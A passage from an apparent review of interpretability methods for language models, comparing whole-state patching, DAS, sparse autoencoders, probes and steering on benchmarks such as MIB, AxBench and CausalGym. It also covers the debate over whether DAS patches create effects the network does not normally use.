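Whole-state patching gets a perfect score on the answer letter without any interpretation of the network. Once the network has determined the letter, replacing the entire vector at the last token brings over the source's answer. The method also did well on the answer position at some layers, presumably because the vector there holds the position and not yet the letter. More sophisticated methods can add little where the variable is already isolated. In the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, whole-state patching reached 99% for the position on the artificial questions, compared with 100% for DAS.

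### Why DAS is a skyline

Mueller and colleagues call DAS a "skyline", a high reference point for judging methods that build their features without a causal model. They do not find its lead surprising, because DAS is trained to produce the same agreement with the causal model that IIA measures. The test pairs are new, so DAS cannot succeed by memorising, but its training still gives it an advantage on this measure.

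A skyline is not a strict upper limit. DAS reached 94% for the answer letter at its best layer, where whole-state patching reached 100%. A large enough DAS subspace could have matched that score, so either the subspace was too small or training stopped at a poor solution. Mueller and colleagues did not search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, and they expect others to improve on their scores.

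The averages over layers are also hard to interpret. A variable need not be present at every layer, and failing to find it where it is absent is not an error. DAS may have a higher average because it finds variables that the other methods miss, or because its training can produce the predicted output at layers that do not normally hold the variable. The benchmark scores alone do not distinguish these explanations. The same concern led to the selectivity measure in CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks.

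The gap between DAS and the SAE is therefore poor evidence about supervision in general. The SAE entry is partly supervised because of its mask. It is fairer to compare SAEs with neurons and principal components, because all three use the same kind of mask and differ only in the features it can select. SAE features did about as well as neurons at locating the continent and clearly worse at locating the answer position. Across the four tests of answer position on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, the SAE's best layer even scored below whole-state patching.

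That last result is odd, because a mask that switched on every SAE feature should do about as well as exchanging the whole vector, apart from whatever information the SAE fails to reconstruct. Either the missing information mattered or training did not find a good mask. The artificial questions provide only about 100 training examples, which is not much for choosing among thousands of features.

The SAEs were also general-purpose ones that other groups had already released. MIB's results are good evidence that these SAEs offer no better units than neurons for these variables, but an SAE trained on the task might have done better, as in the 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues that Potts cites.

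The sentences about Mary and John gave a less decisive result. Mueller and colleagues used four attention heads in GPT-2 identified by earlier researchers, and tried to separate the identity of the repeated name from its position. They measured the squared error between the network's preference for the right name and the causal model's prediction. DAS and neurons with a mask had nearly the same error for position (2.20 and 2.22), but DAS had a lower error for identity (2.08 compared with 2.35).

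### SAE features as probes

A researcher who only wants to know whether a concept is present in a text can train a probe. Training it on SAE features may help when labels are scarce, because a classifier has less to learn if one of its inputs already corresponds to the concept.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page, working mainly with Gemma-2 9B. For each task, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with probes trained on the original activation vectors, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

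One study compared two hypothetical researchers who choose the probe that does best on a validation set for each task. The first has only ordinary probes, and the second also has SAE probes. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happens to do best on the final test. With plenty of data, the second researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse results on average than the first.

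Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes gave no average advantage with very few examples, or when one class was much rarer than the other. When they flipped some of the training labels, logistic regression did at least as well as an SAE probe on average. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, SAE probes often generalised worse. For example, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

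Kantamneni and colleagues traced one earlier claim in favour of SAE probes to a weak comparison. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information from the whole text.

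The SAE features did help the researchers notice problems in the data. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but its activations repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the official label for 25% of them. Logistic regression could also identify suspicious sentences, so the discovery did not require an SAE. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe.

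This result makes sense because a probe trained on wrong labels can learn the errors, and the SAE's developers had trained the feature without those labels. It is only one case, but it shows that a concept learned without supervision can be more useful than one learned from labels when the labels are doubtful.

Probing performance measures an SAE's quality only indirectly. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's own features might give a probe only a small advantage. Their results are stronger evidence against using SAEs for classification than against the idea that some SAE features correspond to the model's own.

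### Steering with AxBench

Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs came from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that a concept appears in the text. In 2024, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Potts objects that Anthropic did not compare the result with simpler methods, such as asking the model to mention the bridge.

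*AxBench* (Wu, Arora, Geiger, Potts and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B. Each concept had 72 texts that expressed it, written by a language model, and 72 that did not. The final detection test also included harder negative examples, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense.

Most of the steering methods add a direction w to the activation vector h:

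h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the strength. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, defines w as the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. A linear probe supplies the direction that best separates the two groups. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains one direction both to recognise the concept and to make the model more likely to produce the example texts when that direction is added to the activations.

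A language model judged each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A model that constantly mentions the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

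| Method | What the labelled texts determine | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Extra weights added to the model | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | A direction for detecting and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | A direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, original feature | Nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Which feature to use | 0.917 | 0.157 |
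| Linear probe | A direction for detecting | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best, followed by LoRA and other kinds of fine-tuning. SAEs did much worse than ReFT-r1 at both steering and detection. The detection test seems to have been fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, but the original SAE features scored far below that.

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it steered worse than an SAE feature found without labels. Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Dalton's probes for the carry had the same weakness. Labels therefore help with steering only if the method uses them to find the right kind of direction. Training on the output does not guarantee good steering either, since another method that learned its direction from the example texts scored only 0.026.

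The choice of concepts makes the results for SAEs harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features. This should favour SAEs, because every concept has its own feature in the dictionary. But if a description is wrong, the SAE has to steer towards a concept that its feature does not represent, while the supervised methods learn from texts that fit the description.

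The jump in detection from 0.695 to 0.917 suggests that this happened often, since a different feature frequently matched the description better than the original one. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE scores partly reflect the quality of the descriptions. Bad descriptions cannot be the whole explanation, however, because choosing the features with labelled texts did not improve steering.

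### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimates SAEs. They replaced the machine-written descriptions with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A tag such as "baseball" becomes a feature's label if the feature is active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts.

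To measure the match, they counted the posts where feature and tag agreed (TP), those where the feature was active without the tag (FP), and those with the tag where the feature was not active enough (FN):

match = 2TP / (2TP + w · FP + FN)

The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. At the setting they chose, a tag found on 1% of posts has a w of about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. With w at 10, 80 agreements, 10 false alarms and 20 misses give a match of 0.57, compared with 0.84 if w were 1. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

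Steering with these pairs in Gemma-2 9B scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several of the websites, but still below prompting. Features selected only for matching a tag did almost as well as those that had also passed the check on their likely effect. This is mildly surprising because better detection did not lead to better steering in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute the difference partly to AxBench using a single steering strength for all features. This is incorrect, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept.

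The way Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts is a more likely explanation. AxBench tests each method on a fixed list of concepts, whereas they searched a large table of features and tags for the best-matching pairs, so tags without a good feature dropped out. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well when they are labeled correctly, but not that a researcher with a particular concept in mind will find a feature for it.

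The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own list of concepts. Stack Exchange tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. Jørgensen and Hansen answer that SAE features now come close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, the part of the score that depends on the label. That supports their view that the old labels were poor. They do not claim that steering is ready for practical use, and describe it as a kind of controlled damage to the model.

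The reply also changes what is being tested. The features are selected using human-written tags, so the success depends on both a dictionary built without supervision and a heavily supervised selection step.

### Does a known concept make an SAE unnecessary?

These results bear on Geiger's argument that a researcher who can describe a feature should train it with supervision. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, he recommends a probe to predict a concept, steering or fine-tuning to control it, and DAS to understand its role in the computation. On this view, SAEs would have no place in any important application where the concept is known.

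Most of the evidence favors supervised methods. DAS was better than masks over SAE features at swapping variables, ordinary probes were at least as good as SAEs at classification, and ReFT-r1 was better than SAEs at steering. Supervised data are also cheap. Wu and colleagues report a price of less than $0.00006 per text, so 144 examples for a new concept cost under a cent. Potts estimates that the computing power to train Gemma Scope, the large collection of SAEs used in AxBench, would cost more than $200,000. A single SAE can be far cheaper, but a researcher interested in a few concepts would still spend less on supervised directions.

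But his argument assumes too readily that describing a concept produces a better feature. In AxBench, the linear probe used the same labelled texts as ReFT-r1 but steered worse than the SAE. The mislabelled sentences in the grammar dataset show that examples can also misrepresent the concept. In another of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A probe trained on the last token can score well by learning punctuation, even if its designer specified the concept correctly.

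DAS also requires more than a description of the concept. To locate the position of a multiple-choice answer, a researcher needs a causal model that predicts the output after each swap, and pairs of questions that separate the position from the letter. Someone who can recognise sarcasm in a text without knowing how a language model uses it could train a probe for sarcasm, but could not write the causal model for DAS.

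The argument also weakens the case for supervised steering, because a researcher who can describe a concept can ask the model for it in a prompt, and in AxBench prompting worked better than any change to the activations. Geiger accepts this, and says in the same talk that he has not yet seen a setting where steering is clearly the right choice. He suggests looking for one where the prompt is already full of other instructions.

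### Concepts that nobody has specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the poor results with continued interest in SAEs. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, they argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for probing and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept.

They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher cannot say in advance that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise but not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

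Their main example is a study led by Movva that looks for concepts that predict how many clicks a headline gets. The researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, select the most predictive features, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests attract more readers." The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or directly asking a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

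Another example comes from Anthropic's work on a language model that writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the researchers found an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line, and further interventions supported this. A researcher could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after thinking to look for a planned word at that point.

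Peng and colleagues also explain why errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a researcher can label new texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a bad detector, but it can still lead a researcher to the right hypothesis.

Geiger's argument is compatible with much of this, since it concerns concepts that a researcher can already describe. AxBench also combines the two approaches. Wu and colleagues trained supervised directions for 16,000 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features, and these directions were better than those the SAEs had learned without supervision.

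The claim that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts has been tested less thoroughly than the claim that they are poor at locating known ones. The poor results come from comparisons over hundreds of concepts, while the good results on discovery come from fewer applications, some by the same researchers who now argue for the distinction. Potts doubts that exploration with SAEs is as free as their supporters suggest, because nobody has shown that SAEs reliably find a model's most general or most common concepts. Discovery also involves some supervision. In the headline study, click counts determined which features the researchers examined.

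Peng and colleagues mention some encouraging results for SAEs on known concepts and do not claim that SAEs must fail there. They explain the failures by pointing out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the original activations can use more. This explanation is only partly convincing, because a probe trained on few examples might do better with fewer, more meaningful inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested that situation and still found no advantage from using SAEs.

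### Benchmarks with preset concepts

Scores for known concepts strongly influenced the field. According to Peng and colleagues, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of SAEs in response to results like these. However, when a benchmark uses a fixed list of concepts, a method earns no credit for finding an important concept missing from the list. Such a benchmark can also favour supervised methods, because the designer has already chosen what to look for.

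Olah and Jermyn's argument for exploration without fixed measures applies most strongly when researchers do not yet know which units a language model uses, because any list of target concepts is then a guess.

Potts grants that benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas, but he warns that without them an exploratory phase can go on indefinitely. His example comes from linguistics. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a "program" rather than a theory in 1995, and linguists still describe it that way more than 30 years later.

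Potts adds that benchmarks don't have to be permanent. He and his colleagues made AxBench in a few months on a very small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could produce a new version every week as ideas change. As a co-author of AxBench, he has an interest in the matter, and he admits to some sour grapes about the attention Anthropic receives.

His answer addresses the cost of benchmarks better than their content, because a weekly AxBench would still begin with a list of concepts. The headline study suggests a more direct solution. Its researchers let each method propose concepts and counted how many predicted clicks, so they did not need to know the right answers in advance. Researchers could judge discoveries about language models similarly, by counting how many of a method's proposed concepts hold up under interventions on new prompts.

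## Can training towards a causal target create the effect it is meant to detect?

The MIB scores did not show whether DAS finds variables that other methods miss or produces the predicted outputs at sites that do not normally hold those variables. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the second can happen. They describe patches that change the output as a causal model predicts, but through a pathway the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

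### A coordinate that never varies

Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a small network that has three hidden neurons and outputs its input, x. The first and third neurons copy x and the second is always 0, so the hidden state is (x, 0, x) and varies along the direction (1, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is twice the second neuron plus the third, or 0 + x = x.

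The first neuron is causally disconnected, meaning that no change to it affects the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on ordinary inputs (here it is always 0) but would change the output if set to another value. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so a successful patch should make the network output 5. Patching the third neuron does this. So does patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one:

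| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after patching the third neuron | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The base is at 0.71 along this combined direction, and the source is at 3.54. DAS moves the base to the source's position, which adds 2 to each of the first two neurons and leaves the third at its base value of 1. The output still becomes 5, because the second neuron now has a value that no input can give it.

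A patch can work only if the activation along the patched direction differs between the two inputs and the direction also affects the output. Here the difference comes from the first neuron and the effect from the second, so patching either one alone would not change the output. Both successful patches have an IIA of 100%, so training a search only on the output does not favor the third neuron.

### A feed-forward block in GPT-2

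Makelov and colleagues then looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. According to earlier research on this circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

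They used DAS to find a single direction for the name's position in the hidden neurons of that block, and another in the full activation vector after layer 8. The base and source in each pair differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name.

The logit difference measures how strongly the model favors the right name. It is the logarithm of the right name's probability divided by the wrong name's. Before patching, it averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. The table shows how much of this difference each patch removed. At 100% the average difference is zero, and above 100% it favors the wrong name.

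| What the patch exchanges | Feed-forward block | Full activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Exchanging the DAS direction in the feed-forward block removed almost half of the preference, but exchanging the whole block slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part. Such parts are easy to find in this block because its 3,072 hidden neurons feed only 768 outputs, leaving at least 2,304 disconnected dimensions. In the full activation vector, no direction is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the DAS direction that has no effect on the three main name-picking heads, which made little difference.

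Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. The block's learned weights do not explain it either. When Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on a block with random weights and added the patch's effect to the real block's output, the new direction removed even more of the preference. They conclude that such a direction depends more on the block's position in the network than on what it has learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components.

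They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain a result in model editing, where researchers change a few weights to replace one fact with another. Earlier research had found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that many of these edits are nearly equivalent to changing the activations along a single direction with a large disconnected part. It is fine for an edit to use a dormant route, since its purpose is to change the model, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

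### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions show how networks distribute information, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

Their example is the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone accepts as a correct answer. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction would also be an illusion.

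However, the result depends on the length of the remainder, which is 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace that the remainder spans, which requires a direction of length 1, and with that length the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, whereas according to a footnote in the reply it would make the loss larger. The test still does not work in the toy network, because the network has only one output. The remainder of every direction that affects that output points along (0, 2, 1), so after rescaling the supposedly illusory direction passes too. The test can only tell directions apart in a network with more outputs, such as the block in GPT-2.

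Wu and colleagues have a stronger case for their general point that the states inputs produce need not be at right angles to the disconnected directions. In the toy network, these states vary along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first neuron, so an accurate description of how the state changes must include a disconnected part. Finding such a part in a direction is therefore not enough to show that the direction is wrong.

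Makelov and colleagues also note that, since x = x − x + x, there are two ways to describe how the toy network copies its input. They show that a rotation of the hidden neurons makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the coordinate that carries the signal, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. Similarly, the block in GPT-2 might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch might separate them. They consider this unlikely because strong signals should rarely cancel exactly, and because the random block gave the same result. They add that a rotation that made the GPT-2 direction look natural would have to mix neurons from components that seem to do different jobs.

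The reply also disputes the experimental evidence. The direction in the feed-forward block had an IIA of only 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues interpret such a score as a failure to find any structure. They also warn that percentages of a logit difference can mislead, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. GPT-2 favors the right name much more strongly than in that example, and the same kind of reduction takes its odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues defend the percentage because several components normally share the signal, so three contributions of this size would reverse the answer.

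The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The causal model here amounts to "give the source's answer", which is true of any network that gives answers. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design, and that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Their experiments on GPT-2 largely agree with those of Makelov and colleagues. For the name's position, DAS reached an IIA of 11% just before layer 8 and 70% in the full activation vector after it. Within the layer, it reached 48% in the output of the attention heads and 4% in the feed-forward block, so attention seems to supply the information. No single head scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%, which suggests that the information is spread across many heads.

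So both groups would advise against concluding that the feed-forward block represents the name's position. They differ on what to call a direction that has an effect there, and whether it is worth knowing about. Potts, a co-author of the reply, wrote in 2026 that the structure is mathematically real, but that its relevance is a difficult philosophical question. He asks whether anyone would care about an ability to sing opera that could appear only in impossible circumstances. The structure's relevance depends on what the researcher is claiming. A route that no input can activate does not help explain the network's ordinary answers, but it matters for knowing what an intervention could make the network do.

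### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In GPT-2, one direction in the feed-forward block had a much larger effect than the whole block. The preprint *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens and measures how common it is. It compares each learned direction with whole-state patching at the same site, because whole-state patching involves no training and transfers everything the network computes there.

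Their explanation begins with an approximation for small changes:

effect of patching along d ≈ (w · d)(d · Δ)

- d is a direction of length 1.
- Δ is the source's activation vector minus the base's.
- w is the slope, which says how quickly the preference for the source's answer rises as each entry of the vector increases.
- The dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

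If a set of perpendicular directions covers the whole space, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores the curvature of the network's response. If patching the whole state has an effect of 1 and patching one direction has an effect of 3, the other directions must have a combined effect of −2.

The toy network is linear, so the effects of exchanging each part separately add up exactly to the effect of exchanging the whole state. When the source is 5 and the base is 1, exchanging the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by 4, the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 by −4, and the third neuron by 4, for a total of 4.

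Tanyel and Ayvaz also work out how large a part's effect can be. If all pairs share the same slope direction, and θ is the angle between it and the average change of the state, then

largest effect / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

When the angle between the change and the slope is 45 degrees, the largest effect from exchanging a single direction is 1.2 times the effect of exchanging the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of 3.3. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between the change and the slope. The difference between the inputs determines how far the state moves along this direction, and the output is sensitive to that movement. At 90 degrees, exchanging the whole state has no effect, but exchanging the halfway direction still does. Makelov and colleagues described this combination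 of disconnected and dormant directions. Smaller angles produce a milder version, in which the learned effect is partly the network's own and partly an excess.

### Changing only the objective

A method can select only effects that the network can produce, and its training objective determines which ones it selects. DAS normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable. If whole-state patching gives this answer a probability of 0.9, a direction that raises it to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.11 to 0.01. Training therefore favours a direction with a larger effect than patching the whole state.

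Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the last activation vector before the output. Exchanging that vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, so the correct effect size is known. They trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. After they excluded tasks with too few test pairs or no clear effect of the input, 1,168 task-model combinations remained. In 1,103 of them, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than replacing the whole input. Its median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model.

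They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same random directions with a squared error that penalised effects either smaller or larger than that of replacing the input. The results now differed from that effect by a median of only 3%. A third objective, which matches the model's whole next-token distribution to the one it produces on the source, gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times the effect. Most of the excess at this site therefore came from the objective.

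DAS still exceeded the reference on sentences about Mary and John with unfamiliar wording, in all 13 models that Tanyel and Ayvaz counted. Testing on separate data can't detect a direction that pushes every example too far, although it can detect one that fits particular names.

They also considered whether a second feature might be opposing the one they wanted to study. Some pairs changed the subject of a sentence from "minister" to "senators", which alters both the noun and its number. If changing the noun counteracted the effect of changing the number, whole-state patching would look too weak. But the excess was just as large on pairs that changed only the number, and changing only the noun had no effect on average.

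Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 18,221 sites inside six small models, where a site is one part of a sentence at one layer. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at about 90% of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small. Their median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, though one in ten exceeded 43%.

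Much of the excess inside the network arises because a patched vector can attract attention from later tokens. Keeping every later attention pattern as it was in the base run removed 58% of the total excess, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

The squared error worked less well inside the network when the target was the effect of replacing the entire input. Most sites carry only part of that effect, so the target was too high and DAS again produced a larger effect than whole-state patching. The excess nearly disappeared when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. But a method trained to match that number gives no independent evidence of how much the site contributes, since whole-state patching has already measured it.

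A direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching without any training. The average difference between the two kinds of input and the average slope each gave about 0.9 times the effect of whole-state patching. A direction halfway between them, which the researchers calculated without training, gave 2.1 times the effect. Training with cross-entropy tends to find directions of this kind, but the network already responds to them.

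These results call for a different classification from supervised and unsupervised. Linear probes and DAS both count as supervised in the broad sense, but a probe is fitted to the activation vectors and DAS to the effect of an intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore sort methods by their objective:

| Objective | Examples | Does it favour effects above whole-state patching? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the largest effect | DAS with cross-entropy | Yes |
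| Aims at a particular effect | DAS with a squared error | Only if the target is too high for the site |
| Ignores the effect | Linear probes, difference in means, PCA | No |

On this account, a causal target inflates an effect when the training objective continues to reward stronger agreement with the target. Using labels or a hypothesis is not enough on its own to inflate the effect.

### The CausalGym ranking

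CausalGym, the benchmark of linguistic tasks, ranks seven methods by how far their patches shift the model towards the source's answer. DAS scored highest. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those for whole-state patching and found that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on model size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the benchmark's released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and the source and affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in only 76 of 600. When they corrected the code and repeated the affected tasks on five models, probes and difference in means rose to about the level of whole-state patching, but DAS remained above every other method. The error therefore made some simple methods look worse than they were, but it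 did not cause DAS to score above whole-state patching.

To test whether DAS was ahead because it found better locations, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's results in six models and measured whole-state patching at the locations where DAS did best. DAS's excess over whole-state patching at those locations accounted for the entire gap between the two methods, so the gap did not come from finding places where the network itself has a larger effect.

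CausalGym's published ranking orders methods by size of effect, which favors DAS. The benchmark also has a safeguard called selectivity, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS was ahead of whole-state patching in only the two smallest of nine models.

Some conclusions drawn from DAS do not change. CausalGym used DAS to trace how a model handles words such as "ever", which usually need a word such as "no" earlier in the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same path with whole-state patching in the model they checked. They also repeated another group's experiment, in which a DAS direction for sentiment had scored 109.8% on a scale where whole-state patching scores exactly 100%. They got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not score above 100% at all.

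Benchmarks that use IIA, such as MIB, can miss an excess effect from DAS. If DAS and whole-state patching both produce every predicted answer, they both score 100%, even if DAS pushes the model much further towards those answers. But at about half of the sites where DAS had an excess effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching. DAS can therefore also score higher on IIA by producing answers that the network would not produce through that site.

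### A check against whole-state patching

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Because some information may work only in combination, also measure how much the site adds when one other part of the sentence is exchanged at the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
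3. If whole-state patching has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed, to see how much of its effect depends on changed attention. The whole procedure needs at most five patched runs per test pair.

One of their examples uses the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source has words of the opposite sentiment. In the table, 1 is the effect of replacing the entire input:

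| Site | Whole-state patching | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last vector before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", DAS has about the same effect as the whole state. A map based only on DAS would make "cherished" look even more important, although much less passes through that site in the network. Nearly all of the excess at "cherished" depends on changed attention. At the last vector, the excess comes from the angle between the change and the slope, and attention has no effect.

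The check measures the size of an effect, not whether a direction represents the right variable. The misleading direction in the toy network would pass because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. By contrast, the DAS direction in GPT-2's full activation vector has an excess (140.7% compared with 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues give good independent evidence that the model uses it. Attention heads that signal the name's position write to this direction, and it closely resembles the direction the name-picking heads are most sensitive to.

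Whole-state patching is also a less suitable reference when the causal model predicts something other than the source's own answer. This doesn't happen in any of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, but it does when a researcher copies the inner sum from 3 * (2 + 1) into 2 * (3 + 5). The predicted answer is then 6. If the vector holds both the sum and the multiplier, replacing all of it gives 9, and a direction that isolates the sum should do better. The same problem arises with the facts about cities in MIB, where a successful patch must change the country without changing the language. DAS's advantage on those tests could therefore be real.

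The reference may also omit a site's contribution if the site has an effect only in combination with several other parts of the sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that the check cannot settle the dispute over illusions. If two real signals cancel inside a block, whole-state patching will show no effect, just as it would if the block contained neither. Their results are recent, and the detailed results from inside the network come mainly from models with at most a billion weights. The comparison is simple enough for other researchers to repeat on their own models.

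### States outside the normal range

Patching part of a vector combines pieces of two runs, so the result may be a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, shows that this is common. They compared natural activation vectors with those produced by DAS, by patching along an average difference, and by SAEs. They measured the gap with the Earth Mover's Distance, which is roughly how far one cloud of points would have to move to become the other. For all three methods, the altered vectors were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other.

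Unsupervised features can therefore have this problem too. Replacing the original vector with an SAE's imperfect reconstruction changes the state before a researcher adjusts any feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result about parts and wholes does not carry over directly to SAEs, because dictionary directions are usually not perpendicular and their effects need not be additive. Whole-state patching can still serve as a comparison.

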